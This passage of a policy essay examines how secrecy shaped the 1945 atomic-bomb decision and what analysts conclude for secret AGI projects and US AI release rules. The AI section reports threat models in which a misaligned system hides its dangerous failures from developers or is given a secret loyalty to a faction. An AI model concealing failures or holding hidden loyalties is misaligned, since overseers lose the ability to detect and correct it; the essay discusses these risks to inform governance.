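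The war has made the question more urgent but has not changed the rule. In November 2026, more than 200 organisations urged Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*). Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of war, said the Pentagon is "increasing" the nuclear options available to the president for deterring or responding to "a nuclear contingency" (Klippenstein, 2026, *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*).

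Congress has shown little sign of acting. According to Resistbot, the first-use bill has no Republican cosponsors in either chamber. Campaigners are also backing two broader resolutions, H. Res. 317 and S. Res. 323, which Back from the Brink's *Our Congressional Resolutions* (2025) describes as a call for American leadership in eliminating nuclear weapons. Any measure that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

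## Did secrecy cause the decision to rest with so few people?

Everyone now knows that nuclear weapons exist, yet one person can still order their use, so secrecy is not the only reason such a decision can rest with very few people. In 1945 secrecy looks like the obvious cause, because people could hardly argue about a weapon they had never heard of, but there are three other possible explanations. Governments at war normally leave military decisions to a few commanders. A programme that had cost $2 billion was hard to stop. And most of the people who could have objected may have wanted to use the bomb anyway.

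According to *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013), fewer than a dozen people dealt with wartime policy on the bomb, "in the name of secrecy as well as simplification". Roosevelt might well have wanted simplicity even if he had nothing to hide. One way to separate the two motives is to look at how the United States decided to firebomb Tokyo in 1945, using weapons that were not secret.

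### The firebombing of Tokyo

On the night of 9 March 1945, about 325 American B-29s dropped 1,665 tons of incendiary bombs on a crowded residential part of Tokyo. By morning the fire had destroyed nearly 16 square miles and left more than a million people homeless. The Tokyo police counted 83,793 dead, but *It Made a Lot of Sense to Kill Skilled Workers* (Searle, 2002) considers that figure almost certainly too low. *Improvised Destruction* (Ralph, 2006) puts the toll at roughly 100,000, and HistoryNet puts it at 105,000. *American Fire Bombing and Atomic Bombing of Japan in History and Memory* (2016) suggests it may have been nearer 200,000, given how densely people lived there. Even the police figure is higher than the roughly 70,000 people the Hiroshima bomb killed immediately.

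General Curtis LeMay, who had commanded the bombers in the Mariana Islands for only seven weeks, gave the order. Precision attacks on aircraft factories had failed, largely because of cloud and very strong winds, and General Arnold was pressing for results. LeMay decided to send the planes in low, at night and without their guns. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* calls the decision "his alone" and reports that Arnold heard of the plan only the day before. In *Firebombing of Japan*, the historian Conrad Crane says LeMay made sure his report arrived on a day when Arnold was away, and suspects LeMay feared Arnold would interfere.

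Searle objects that LeMay chose only the tactics. Air planners had studied how to burn Japanese cities since 1943, and the Joint Chiefs approved urban industrial areas as targets in April 1944. A month later, an advisory committee recommended starting the attacks in March 1945. Ralph replies that these plans covered six cities, but the campaign eventually burned 67, and that nobody above LeMay ordered the low-level attack. Both can be right, since the chiefs approved the type of target and LeMay decided when and how to attack it. The president and the secretary of war took no part in either version. Vannevar Bush had told Arnold in October 1944 that someone "at a high level" would have to decide on "the humanitarian aspects" of burning cities. Ralph finds no record that Arnold took the question to anyone above him.

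The public soon knew about the raid. The Air Forces had a policy of "factual reporting" on the B-29s, and about two weeks later Time described the red clouds over Tokyo and credited a new incendiary bomb, the M-69. On 30 May a front-page headline in the *New York Times* said a million people had died in Tokyo, which was far too high. Time's *BATTLE OF THE SKIES*, about two later raids, described bombers sending "fire crackling through the heart" of the city and made fun of Japanese radio for mourning a teahouse in the palace garden.

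Few Americans complained about the raids. HistoryNet argues that the silence of the press and lawmakers amounted to permission for LeMay to proceed. According to Ralph, Stimson thought it "appalling that there should be no protest in the United States". His complaint was odd, because he had the authority to stop the raids and did not question Arnold about them until June.

Publicity could worry the generals when they thought Americans might care about the victims. In February 1945, a British officer suggested at a press briefing that the Allies had bombed Dresden partly to hurt civilians. American air commanders were furious, in part because they did not want the public to think they were attacking German civilians. They had less reason to fear the public's reaction to the bombing of Tokyo, and *American Fire Bombing and Atomic Bombing of Japan in History and Memory* suggests that wartime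 racism may explain the difference.

The firebombing is an imperfect comparison with the atomic bomb. LeMay planned the first raid in unusual secrecy, so the public could react only afterwards. But he kept burning cities for five months while newspapers reported it, and neither Congress nor the public made him stop. A few officers could evidently decide to destroy cities without secrecy like the Manhattan Project's. The firebombing is a weaker guide to how people would have reacted to a weapon that also raised the prospect of an arms race with the Soviet Union.

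### Money and momentum

The B-29 programme was far less secret than Groves's, but it created much the same pressure to use what it had produced. The plane cost about $3 billion, one and a half times as much as the atomic bomb, and Arnold ordered 250 of them before one had flown. He feared that without impressive results he would lose the planes to other commanders, and the Air Forces would lose their case for independence from the Army.

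According to Not Even Past, Truman failed to stop a process that already had "enormous momentum". That helps explain why officials used the bomb, but not why so few of them discussed it. Secrecy probably increased the momentum. Arnold had to defend his bombers month by month, whereas most of Congress would learn about Groves's spending all at once, and an unused bomb would have been very hard to explain. Wellerstein adds that secrecy hid the project's change of purpose. If the programme had been open, somebody in Congress would probably have asked in May 1945 why the work was continuing.

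### The invasion plan

The plan to invade Japan was also secret, but far more people took part in the decision. The Army, the Navy and the Air Forces would all have to supply forces, so none of them could go ahead alone. When the Joint Chiefs met on 14 June, the Army was certain that an invasion would be necessary, while the Navy and the Air Forces agreed only to conditional plans. Four days later the chiefs took the question to Truman, who heard a range of casualty estimates before approving the first landing.

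Ordinary military secrecy, then, did not prevent a fairly broad discussion. An atomic attack, like a fire raid, needed only one air command, and no rival service had to agree to it. This may have limited the number of people involved in the decision as much as secrecy did.

The project's stricter rules did help keep the bomb out of the discussion of the invasion. According to *Day 34 book excerpt American Arsenal*, the chiefs planned on 14 June almost as if the bomb did not exist. They may have been cautious because nobody had tested one yet. But an Army paper of 29 June, which Burr includes, suggests that secrecy was part of the reason. The paper recommended demanding Japan's surrender just before the bombing reached its peak. Next to this recommendation, Stimson or someone in his office wrote "S1", the code name for the atomic bomb. The paper itself did not mention the bomb, the most important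 fact for its argument, perhaps because the author was not free to do so.

### People who were left out or told late

Seven members of Congress knew about the bomb. Other members might have questioned the cost and the new target, but their silence about the firebombing of Tokyo gives little reason to think they would have opposed using the bomb on Japan. They could have contributed more on postwar policy. Wellerstein notes that the Interim Committee approved a bill for controlling atomic energy that was so military that Congress rejected it almost immediately.

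Most of the State Department did not know either, and the project's leaders made little use of specialists on Japan. This was probably the most serious gap, because it left physicists to judge what would make Japan surrender. By 12 July, American intelligence knew from reading Japanese diplomatic cables that the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, wanted Soviet help to end the war. After reading an Allied estimate from the same month, the British general Hastings Ismay concluded that once Russia attacked, Japan would probably accept "almost any terms short of the dethronement of the Emperor", according to *Was There a Diplomatic Alternative?* (2021).

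Specialists could have used such evidence to argue for a promise about the emperor before any atomic attack, but they would not all have agreed. Another intercepted cable showed Togo rejecting unconditional surrender, and an Army intelligence officer thought the approach to Moscow might be an attempt to stave off defeat.

Admiral Nimitz, the naval commander in the Pacific, learned of the bomb in February 1945, when Frederick Ashworth brought him a letter on Guam. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes his reply: "This is February, and you're talking about the first of August." He could have estimated how long a blockade alone would take to defeat Japan. General MacArthur seems to have first been officially informed by his copy of the strike order, less than two weeks before Hiroshima. He thought the Japanese would never give up their emperor, and as the future head of the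 occupation he had good reason to argue this strongly.

Outside experts on radiation could have explained what the bomb would do to people who survived the blast. In the U.S. Army account, one scientist recalls that early in the project "we spent little time thinking about the possible effects of the bomb". Oppenheimer did write to General Farrell on 11 May 1945 about the radiological dangers and the need for precautions. The Army needed such advice to protect its own troops, since General Hull was soon considering landing them shortly after atomic attacks.

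### Objections after the war

*Was There a Diplomatic Alternative?* argues that seven of the eight top American commanders thought the bomb militarily unnecessary, and that many military leaders believed this at the time. If so, a wider discussion might have changed the outcome. But most of the statements it cites come from after the war:

| Officer | Objection | When he made it |
|---|---|---|
| MacArthur | His pilot noted that he was "appalled and depressed" by the bomb | 7 August 1945 |
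| Halsey | Bombing civilians was "morally indefensible" | September 1949 |
| Leahy | The bomb was of "no material assistance" in the war against Japan | 1950 memoir |
| King | A naval blockade would in time have starved Japan into submission | 1952 memoir |
| Eisenhower | He had told Stimson in July 1945 of his "grave misgivings" | 1963 memoir |

Eisenhower's story has some support. In 2015 Burr published a diary by an assistant to Ambassador Averell Harriman, which records Eisenhower saying, a few months after the bombings, that he "had hoped that the war might have ended" without the bomb. He evidently did not invent his regret for his memoirs, but the diary does not confirm that he protested to Stimson.

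Leahy did speak up before Hiroshima, but the minutes of the 18 June White House meeting record him objecting to the demand for unconditional surrender, not to the bomb. The admirals' later statements call for some caution, because the Navy was by then competing with the Air Force for money and had reason to play down what bombing had achieved. Not every officer who thought the bomb unnecessary wanted to spare Japanese cities; LeMay reportedly thought it unnecessary because his planes were already destroying them.

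Objections recorded before 6 August, such as Bard's memorandum, Marshall's remarks to Stimson and the Chicago petition, are much better evidence of what a wider debate might have included.

### People who knew

Several of the people who knew about the bomb had doubts, but Marshall, Stimson and Bush all went along with the plan to use it. This suggests that secrecy was not the main reason nobody stopped it.

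Informed critics of the firebombing had no more success. In June 1945 the directors of the Strategic Bombing Survey, some of them morally appalled by the ruins of German cities, met with Arnold's target planners for several days and advised attacking Japan's transport instead of its cities. Arnold preferred LeMay's plan to burn 25 smaller cities. The directors kept arguing, and a directive to General Spaatz dated 25 July, the same day as the atomic strike order, lowered urban areas to fourth priority. Ralph says the directive made essentially no difference to the choice of targets.

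Being informed was therefore not enough, but even the people who knew about the bomb were less well informed than they seem. Marshall and Stimson discussed targets in May without knowing that the Target Committee wanted to aim for city centres, and Oppenheimer did not know the military situation. The security rules also made it hard for people with doubts to find allies, so they tended to object separately and in private.

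### How much secrecy explains

Secrecy is a good explanation for why no outsiders challenged the decision, although the response to the firebombing of Tokyo suggests that a challenge on behalf of Japanese civilians would have been weak. Questions about the Soviet Union, the cost or the surrender terms might have had more effect because they concerned American interests.

Secrecy also helps to explain why nobody had the job of examining alternatives. For the conventional bombing, Arnold had a committee that included economists and lawyers, and later the Survey's directors, to tell him what to attack instead. The atomic bomb had only the Interim Committee, which was mainly concerned with postwar policy. But agreement mattered here too, since officials who took the bomb's use for granted had little reason to appoint a group to consider not using it.

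Secrecy had its clearest effect on Truman. He could read about the fire raids in a newspaper, and he heard about the invasion from the heads of rival services, but for information about the atomic bomb he depended on Stimson, Byrnes and, indirectly, Groves. If he misunderstood what Hiroshima was, secrecy was a large part of the reason, because hardly anyone else could have corrected him.

Secrecy explains much less about why the Army left the timing to its commanders, or why men who knew of the plan and disliked it let it go ahead. The Air Forces handled the bombing of Tokyo in much the same way. With less secrecy, Truman would probably have known more about the target and heard a fuller argument about letting Japan keep its emperor. He would probably still have used the bomb, though perhaps not a second one three days later.

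## What lessons do analysts draw for secret AI projects?

Analysts of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the Manhattan Project is a warning about secrecy or a model to follow. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found secrecy to be a "contested theme". Analysts disagree most sharply about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at all cognitive tasks. Writers on both sides expect the first AGI project to involve the US government and a good deal of secrecy.

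### Too few people judging the risks

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a detailed case against secrecy in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guesses that companies usually announce a new AI capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects the leaders to wait longer with AGI, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. Meanwhile, they would use the system to automate their research and build more powerful systems.

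Only a few teams in an internal silo, plus the leaders and security staff, would know what the newest systems could do. A few dozen people would have to check whether the systems had the goals their makers intended. An equally small group of company leaders and selected White House officials would read the reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

Kokotajlo thinks the company would bring in the White House for its own protection. An employee who exposed a problem might persuade a president who knew nothing about the project to close it. But if the president had already agreed to help keep the technology from China, his first thought about the employee would be "Traitor!" He could not judge the technical evidence himself, and he would hesitate to ask many outside experts because any of them might leak.

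Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system that is misaligned but that the people in charge believe is safe. Developers can correct many failures once they notice them. The dangerous failures are those the system tries to hide, and he expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few. If the system turned out to be aligned, a handful of people would hold unprecedented power.

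Kokotajlo's main historical point is that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from the wrong people. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but Stalin knew more about it than nearly every member of Congress, though seven members had been told something. Kokotajlo similarly expects the Chinese government to find out about an American AGI, whether or not the American public does.

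He also mentions the physicists' fear that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, a story the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tells in more detail in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller noticed that the heat of an atomic explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Further calculations convinced him and his colleagues that it could not. They were right, but secrecy prevented outside review. Ord points out that the men checking the risk also wanted their country to have the bomb.

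The physicists' skill does not reassure Ord. Before a hydrogen bomb test in 1954, scientists at Los Alamos assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion. It contributed so much that the explosion was three times as powerful as they had predicted. Ord thinks the wartime project should have had a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, and a separate group of physicists to analyse the danger independently.

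Both of Ord's measures could work inside a secret project, which makes them a good reply to Kokotajlo. A government could add reviewers without telling the world what it was building. But the project's leaders would choose the reviewers and frame their questions, which weakens the reply. The Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, for example, gave its opinion on a demonstration without knowing the military situation.

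Kokotajlo therefore wants outsiders to see much more. He would start by asking chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. Once a company's systems reached a certain level, it would have to publish how well its best internal models performed. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was using internally, and publish a "safety case", a document explaining why it thought it was not endangering the public. Employees could criticise the safety case online without asking permission. The company would still keep secret its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who stole them could run the model.

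He used to believe that openness would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, though he says he is not confident. Ord's history gives some reason for doubt. One of the most valuable atomic secrets was that a bomb was feasible, because governments were reluctant to spend huge sums without knowing it. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima. A published score showing that AGI existed might have a similar effect on a government that was still hesitating, even if China learned little from it.

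Kokotajlo also concedes that the disclosures he proposes would leave the final decisions with the same tiny group. This is a serious limitation, since Marshall and Stimson knew about the bomb, had doubts and went ahead. Ten thousand researchers would probably be better at finding a technical error than at restraining leaders who had already accepted the risk.

Part of what he predicted seems to be happening. In August 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. It also reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy, so Congress knew at least something about the work. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues that advanced AI needs independent oversight because it has changed from commercial software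 into a strategic national asset.

### One project or several?

A government could reduce racing between AI companies by merging their work into a single programme, as the US Army did with atomic research. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether this would be wise.

It finds advantages in a single project. Western companies would no longer have to hurry to beat one another. Combining their computing power might give the United States a longer lead over China, which would let it pause when AI systems became dangerous. The project would also have fewer security systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection against spies.

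Each advantage has a possible drawback. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal American work. A large government programme might be slow, and politicians who had created it to beat China might find it hard to order a pause. Competition can also improve safety, since companies have a reason to look for faults in one another's systems.

Forethought worries most that a single AI project would gain too much power. If there were several projects, people outside each one would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. With only one, someone could more easily give the AI a secret loyalty to one person or faction without being caught. A single project would also be closer to the government, because officials would have only one to deal with, and it would have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. Laws could require it to share access and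 reveal its capabilities, but Forethought asks what would stop it from "ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power".

The events of 1945 partly support this worry, because Groves had no rivals and hardly anyone outside his project could question what he said about the bomb.

Forethought still calls it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, and tentatively guesses that it is "probably net bad". It lists several ways the guess could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could be secure enough, and a thief does need to find only the weakest of several companies. The guess also depends on how dangerous the AI is. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and a reader who thinks it much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing.

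It concludes that how a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are. A central project could be limited to the basic training and safety testing of models, and required to share near-frontier versions with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could continue, but they would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable system.

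Forethought's later essay *AGI and World Government* says that if AI progress accelerated sharply after the first AGI, whoever built it might determine what happened next for the whole world. They could choose to share their power, but nobody could force them to. *AI centralization and the One Ring* says that how to govern such a project may be "the highest-stakes constitutional design question in history", and suggests that having multiple projects could relieve much of the concern.

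But keeping several companies would not spread power very widely. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the American president's sole authority over nuclear weapons with the power of AI company heads, who decide individually whether to release models that could eventually help others harm millions of people. She thinks the nuclear analogy is useful to the extent that it draws attention to this danger.

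### Mistaken races and lost influence

Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, looks at why scientists join such projects. Szilard kept his idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret for years because he feared its military uses, then pressed the US government to take up the work because he feared a German bomb. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, after his armaments chief and physicists had estimated that a bomb would take three to four years. On this view, the American project deterred nobody and only brought nuclear weapons forward, by perhaps a decade in Belfield's estimate.

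Belfield's second example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Daniel Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. According to secret estimates, the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range missiles by 1961 at the latest, and Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks trying to prevent a surprise attack. In 1961 a new estimate put the number at four, while the United States had about forty. Ellsberg wrote that he and his colleagues had been "countering an illusory threat" and had made the world less safe. Officials classified the new estimate above Top Secret, which Belfield thinks helped the myth persist.

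He wants AI experts to demand good evidence that a rival is racing before they support a race themselves. They could look for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, or for large concentrations of computing power. According to Ord, the first method worked for Soviet scientists, who realised that the Americans must be building a bomb when prominent physicists' names disappeared from the journals.

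Ord defends the decision to race Germany. The Germans had started early and spent more on their V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so they could have afforded a serious attempt. Belfield himself accepts that the scientists were arguably right, given what they knew. Waiting for certainty is also risky, because governments can underestimate a rival too. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take about ten years to build a bomb, but it took four.

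The harder problem is stopping once the reason for racing has gone. In late 1944, the Alsos Mission found that Germany had no atomic bomb, but work on the American one did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, resigned around that time because there was no German bomb to deter. According to Ellsberg, officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why.

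Scientists who stayed had little say in policy. When Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt in October 1941, he mentioned that British scientists also advised on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt reserved such questions for a small political group, and Bush told the American scientists not to discuss them. Ord calls this "a large mistake", because the scientists did much of the most insightful thinking about atomic policy. He would have asked them for written advice that the government was free to ignore, an arrangement it later had with RAND.

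RAND is an awkward example because, as Ellsberg's experience shows, its analysts had access to officials and secret intelligence, but the intelligence was wrong and they based their work on it. Experts need an independent way to check what the government tells them, as well as a chance to advise it. They also need a reliable way to reach the person who decides. Groves and Harrison stopped Szilard's petition from reaching Truman, although Ord and Belfield both write that Byrnes did.

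Belfield thinks scientists could use their power earlier, by refusing to promote or join a race. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) similarly argues that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound moral and political responsibility. Tallarita is less hopeful in *Why would anyone build it?* (2026). He finds that the bomb's creators knew how dangerous it was and built it anyway, for reasons much like those AI developers now give. He expects somebody to build an AI far more intelligent than humans if it is technically possible. If he is right, giving experts more influence would not necessarily slow AI development.

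AI experts can at least speak more freely than Rotblat could. Philbrick (2026) reported in Slate that in September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote on social media that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He probably could not have done so from inside a secret government project.

### The case for state secrecy and command

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, drew nearly the opposite lesson in June 2024. In "IV. The Project", part of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought this could happen without nationalisation, because the leading companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work with the government as defence contractors do.

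He first argued that if Chinese spies made stealing an AGI's weights their top priority, no private company could stop them, and that American caution would then be pointless because a less careful government would have the same system. Proper security would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in a guarded facility and "reduced freedom to leave". These are close to the conditions at Los Alamos, and they would make a resignation like Coxon's much harder.

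Aschenbrenner's second argument was that it would be reckless to leave what might become the most powerful military weapon under "the unilateral command of a random CEO". Democratic governments have constitutions, courts and officers who may refuse illegal orders, and these checks have lasted for centuries. He wrote that the special boards AI companies had set up to govern themselves had collapsed at their first test. He added that competing companies would struggle to slow down together when safety required it.

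This is the best answer to Forethought's fear of concentrated power, because leaving AGI with private companies also concentrates power in people nobody elected. But the checks he relied on did little in 1945. Stimson and Marshall approved the strike order, and the president they worked for may not have understood the target.

In a footnote, Aschenbrenner wrote that Congress and "even the Vice President" had not known about the Manhattan Project, and suggested that the Senate should confirm an AGI project's key officials. (Truman did not know as vice president, but his predecessor, Henry Wallace, did.) Confirmation alone would be a weak safeguard. The Senate had confirmed Stimson as secretary of war, yet most senators learned nothing about the bomb until after the United States used it.

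He also suggested the Quebec Agreement as a model for an alliance of democracies, which could provide "helpful checks and balances". The British experience is discouraging because Churchill gave Britain's consent without knowing which cities the Americans meant to bomb. Allies in an AGI project would need the right to see the plans and enough independence to refuse consent.

Later advocates have emphasized security most. *America's Superintelligence Project (2025)* says that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party) and describes growing calls for deeper government involvement. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and that in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

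Some on the left also want the state to take over AI companies, for different reasons. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave to "oligarchs". A few days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations (2026)*, he explained that he meant expropriation and would never support a bailout. Public ownership would take the decision away from company owners, but it would not determine who in the government made it or who else had to agree.

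In Ord's history, secrecy sometimes worked. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite was suitable for reactors. German physicists got their own measurements wrong and came to depend on heavy water, which had only one source, and the Allies could sabotage it. Ord is cautious about crediting secrecy for this, because Soviet scientists published accurate figures for graphite and the Germans apparently didn't notice.

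In other cases secrecy failed or backfired. A French team ignored Szilard's appeal for secrecy and published evidence in April 1939 that a chain reaction was possible. Within days, German officials held a secret meeting on fission. The first edition of the Smyth Report, in August 1945, included a sentence about a problem that could shut down reactors. The government removed the sentence from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two editions learned that the problem was important.

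Ord estimates that spies obtained key atomic ideas between two months and two years after each breakthrough. If AI secrets leaked at that rate, even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would have little time to work on safety before rivals caught up, so he concludes that safety research must proceed alongside capabilities research. He acknowledges that Soviet spies had unusual advantages, including many foreign sympathisers. But his evidence supports protecting specific technical details more than it supports hiding a whole project. Kokotajlo's compromise, which keeps the weights secret and publishes what the systems can do, fits this evidence better than a return to Groves's methods would.

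*Aschenbrenner's Receipts (2026)* found that by May 2026 events had largely supported Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure, but the political changes he predicted had mostly not happened or had reversed. He predicted a government project by the end of 2028, so that prediction could still come true.

### Rejecting the model

Eric Ross, who reviewed Wellerstein's book, rejects the idea of a new Manhattan Project for AI. He wrote *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* for Common Dreams in 2025, after the Department of Energy had used social media to call for such a project to win the AI race. He argues that secrecy "breeds fear, corrodes public trust, and undermines democratic institutions", and that the atomic scientists' dissent failed because wartime secrecy suppressed it. He wants a global effort to "democratize and demilitarize" technology instead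 of an arms race.

Aschenbrenner would answer that China will not stop just because Americans do. Ross denies that the US faces an existential adversary today, but he does not explain how countries that distrust each other would agree to stop, or how anyone would know they had stopped. The Franck committee's proposal for international control faced the same difficulty.

Governments did consider such a system after the war. Under the American proposals of 1946, an international organisation would have controlled uranium and run all dangerous atomic work. Hatz describes recent studies that revive the idea for AI, and another that argues for sharing the benefits with countries that accept safety rules. She reports that the original plan failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and because several things, including excessive secrecy, weakened support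 for it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study she reviews, conclude that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

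## How closely do today's AI projects resemble the Manhattan Project?

Many of the lessons in that debate assume an AI project much like the one Groves ran. As far as the public knows, the United States has no such project in late 2026. Private companies build the strongest models, and the government has begun to control when they release them. The table compares the bomb project in the summer of 1945 with the work of the leading American AI companies.

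| Feature | Manhattan Project, summer 1945 | Leading American AI companies, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The War Department, with money that most of Congress approved without knowing its purpose | Mainly investors and customers |
| Who employs the staff | The Army, its contractors and universities | Companies that compete for the same people |
| Rival projects | None close to a bomb | Several American companies, and Chinese ones |
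| Who knows the work exists | A few officials and members of Congress, the project's scientists, and Soviet intelligence | Everyone |
| Who sees the strongest unreleased systems | Groves, his superiors and the scientists at Los Alamos | Selected staff, and the officials, partners and testers whom the company lets in |
| Who can order use | Stimson and Marshall approved an order that Groves had written; Truman could have stopped it | Company heads decide on release and the government can delay it; after that, each customer decides |
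| What use consists of | Two attacks that nobody could undo | Continuous use by millions of people, which a company can restrict or stop while it controls the model |

The two cases differ in almost every respect except who sees the strongest unreleased systems, which is a small group in both.

### Five differences, seven years on

Martin and Halina objected to the comparison in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* in 2019, when AI was far weaker. They argued that physicists had done the hard science before 1942, so the Army was mostly paying for engineering. They thought a crash programme for AI would be a much riskier investment because nobody understood the principles of intelligence that well.

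Critics who reject the comparison because nobody yet understands intelligence underrate how much Los Alamos still had to learn. Its scientists gave up the plutonium gun only in 1944. The critics' argument has also been a poor guide to AI, since companies have built very capable models by training larger systems on more data, without first working out what intelligence is. Developers still lack that understanding, which now matters more for safety than for progress because they cannot reliably predict what a new model will do.

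The second difference they identify has held up better. The Manhattan Project had one clear technical goal, and after the Trinity test everyone involved knew they had reached it. Researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI or how to test for it. This also affects who learns of a success, because an AI company may never have a result as clear as the one on 16 July 1945, which had to be telegraphed to the president.

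Martin and Halina estimated that the bomb cost about $30 billion in 2019 dollars and saw no AI project close to that. Their comparison is out of date, because the largest technology companies now spend several times as much in a year, mostly on data centres. But these companies spend openly and need paying customers to earn the money back, whereas Groves relied on Congress not asking what its money was for.

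The last two differences are that the Manhattan Project concentrated the world's experts on one military goal and that it was motivated by fear of Hitler. AI experts still work for competing companies. American officials talk about a race with China, but, as Ross pointed out in Common Dreams, today's developers cannot use a world war as their excuse, and the warnings about their work are public.

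Martin and Halina accepted one similarity, which is that technical specialists often have little influence over how others use what they build. AI is a partial exception so far, since company heads decide when to release a model. The June 2026 events described below suggest that this could change quickly.

### Is a government project inevitable?

Martin and Halina preferred to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private firms built piecemeal and which needed regulation to work on a large scale. The same comparison weakens Aschenbrenner's forecast that the government would take over AGI development because AI would be essential to military competition. Electricity, steel, explosives and computing are essential too, and the American government mostly buys them from private industry.

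Only the last few steps in making most weapons are secret. Someone who wants to copy a B-2 bomber needs its blueprints and engineers, so nobody has to guard the power station that supplies the factory. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees nearly the whole supply chain. A trained model may be a general input, like electricity, that becomes a weapon only when someone adds special tools and secret military information. If so, the government can protect those additions and leave the model to the company.

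By late 2026 this argument looks half right. Washington has not nationalised any of the leading companies, and calls for it to do so are weak evidence that it will. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for far-reaching political control. But a model can be dangerous before any army adapts it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which was extremely good at finding security flaws in software, and withheld it from the public. By May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), a White House that had promised to free AI from regulation was preparing to become its gatekeeper, which it could do without owning the companies.

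### A framework nobody outside can read

Around 1 August 2026, the White House finished a framework for reviewing advanced AI models before their release. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

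Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the text of the framework on 1 September. The group complains that the executive branch is choosing which products companies can release, and to which customers, without oversight from Congress or outside experts, as *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains. The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

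On 30 October the Trump administration refused to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the 60 withheld pages. They include the seven-page framework, 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release, and a draft executive order, the only record the government cited as covering the framework's legal authority. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

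In 1945 the public did not know that the atomic bomb existed. Today the public knows a good deal about AI models, but not the government's rules for releasing them, including who makes the decision. Those rules are a much smaller secret than the bomb was, and a nonprofit can at least go to court over them.

### How the government got there

In 2025, the Department of Energy called for a new Manhattan Project. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Energy Secretary Chris Wright invoked the Manhattan Project again in the department's announcement. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the partners. By July 2026, partners had committed more than $800 million, according to the Department of Energy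 (2026), which is under 3% of the bomb's cost as Martin and Halina give it. Genesis applies AI to science and leaves the companies in charge of their own models, so the comparison is mostly rhetoric.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mattered more. He told the security agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Their developers could volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, whom they could choose together with the government. Trump expressly specified that this was not to be read as a mandatory licence.

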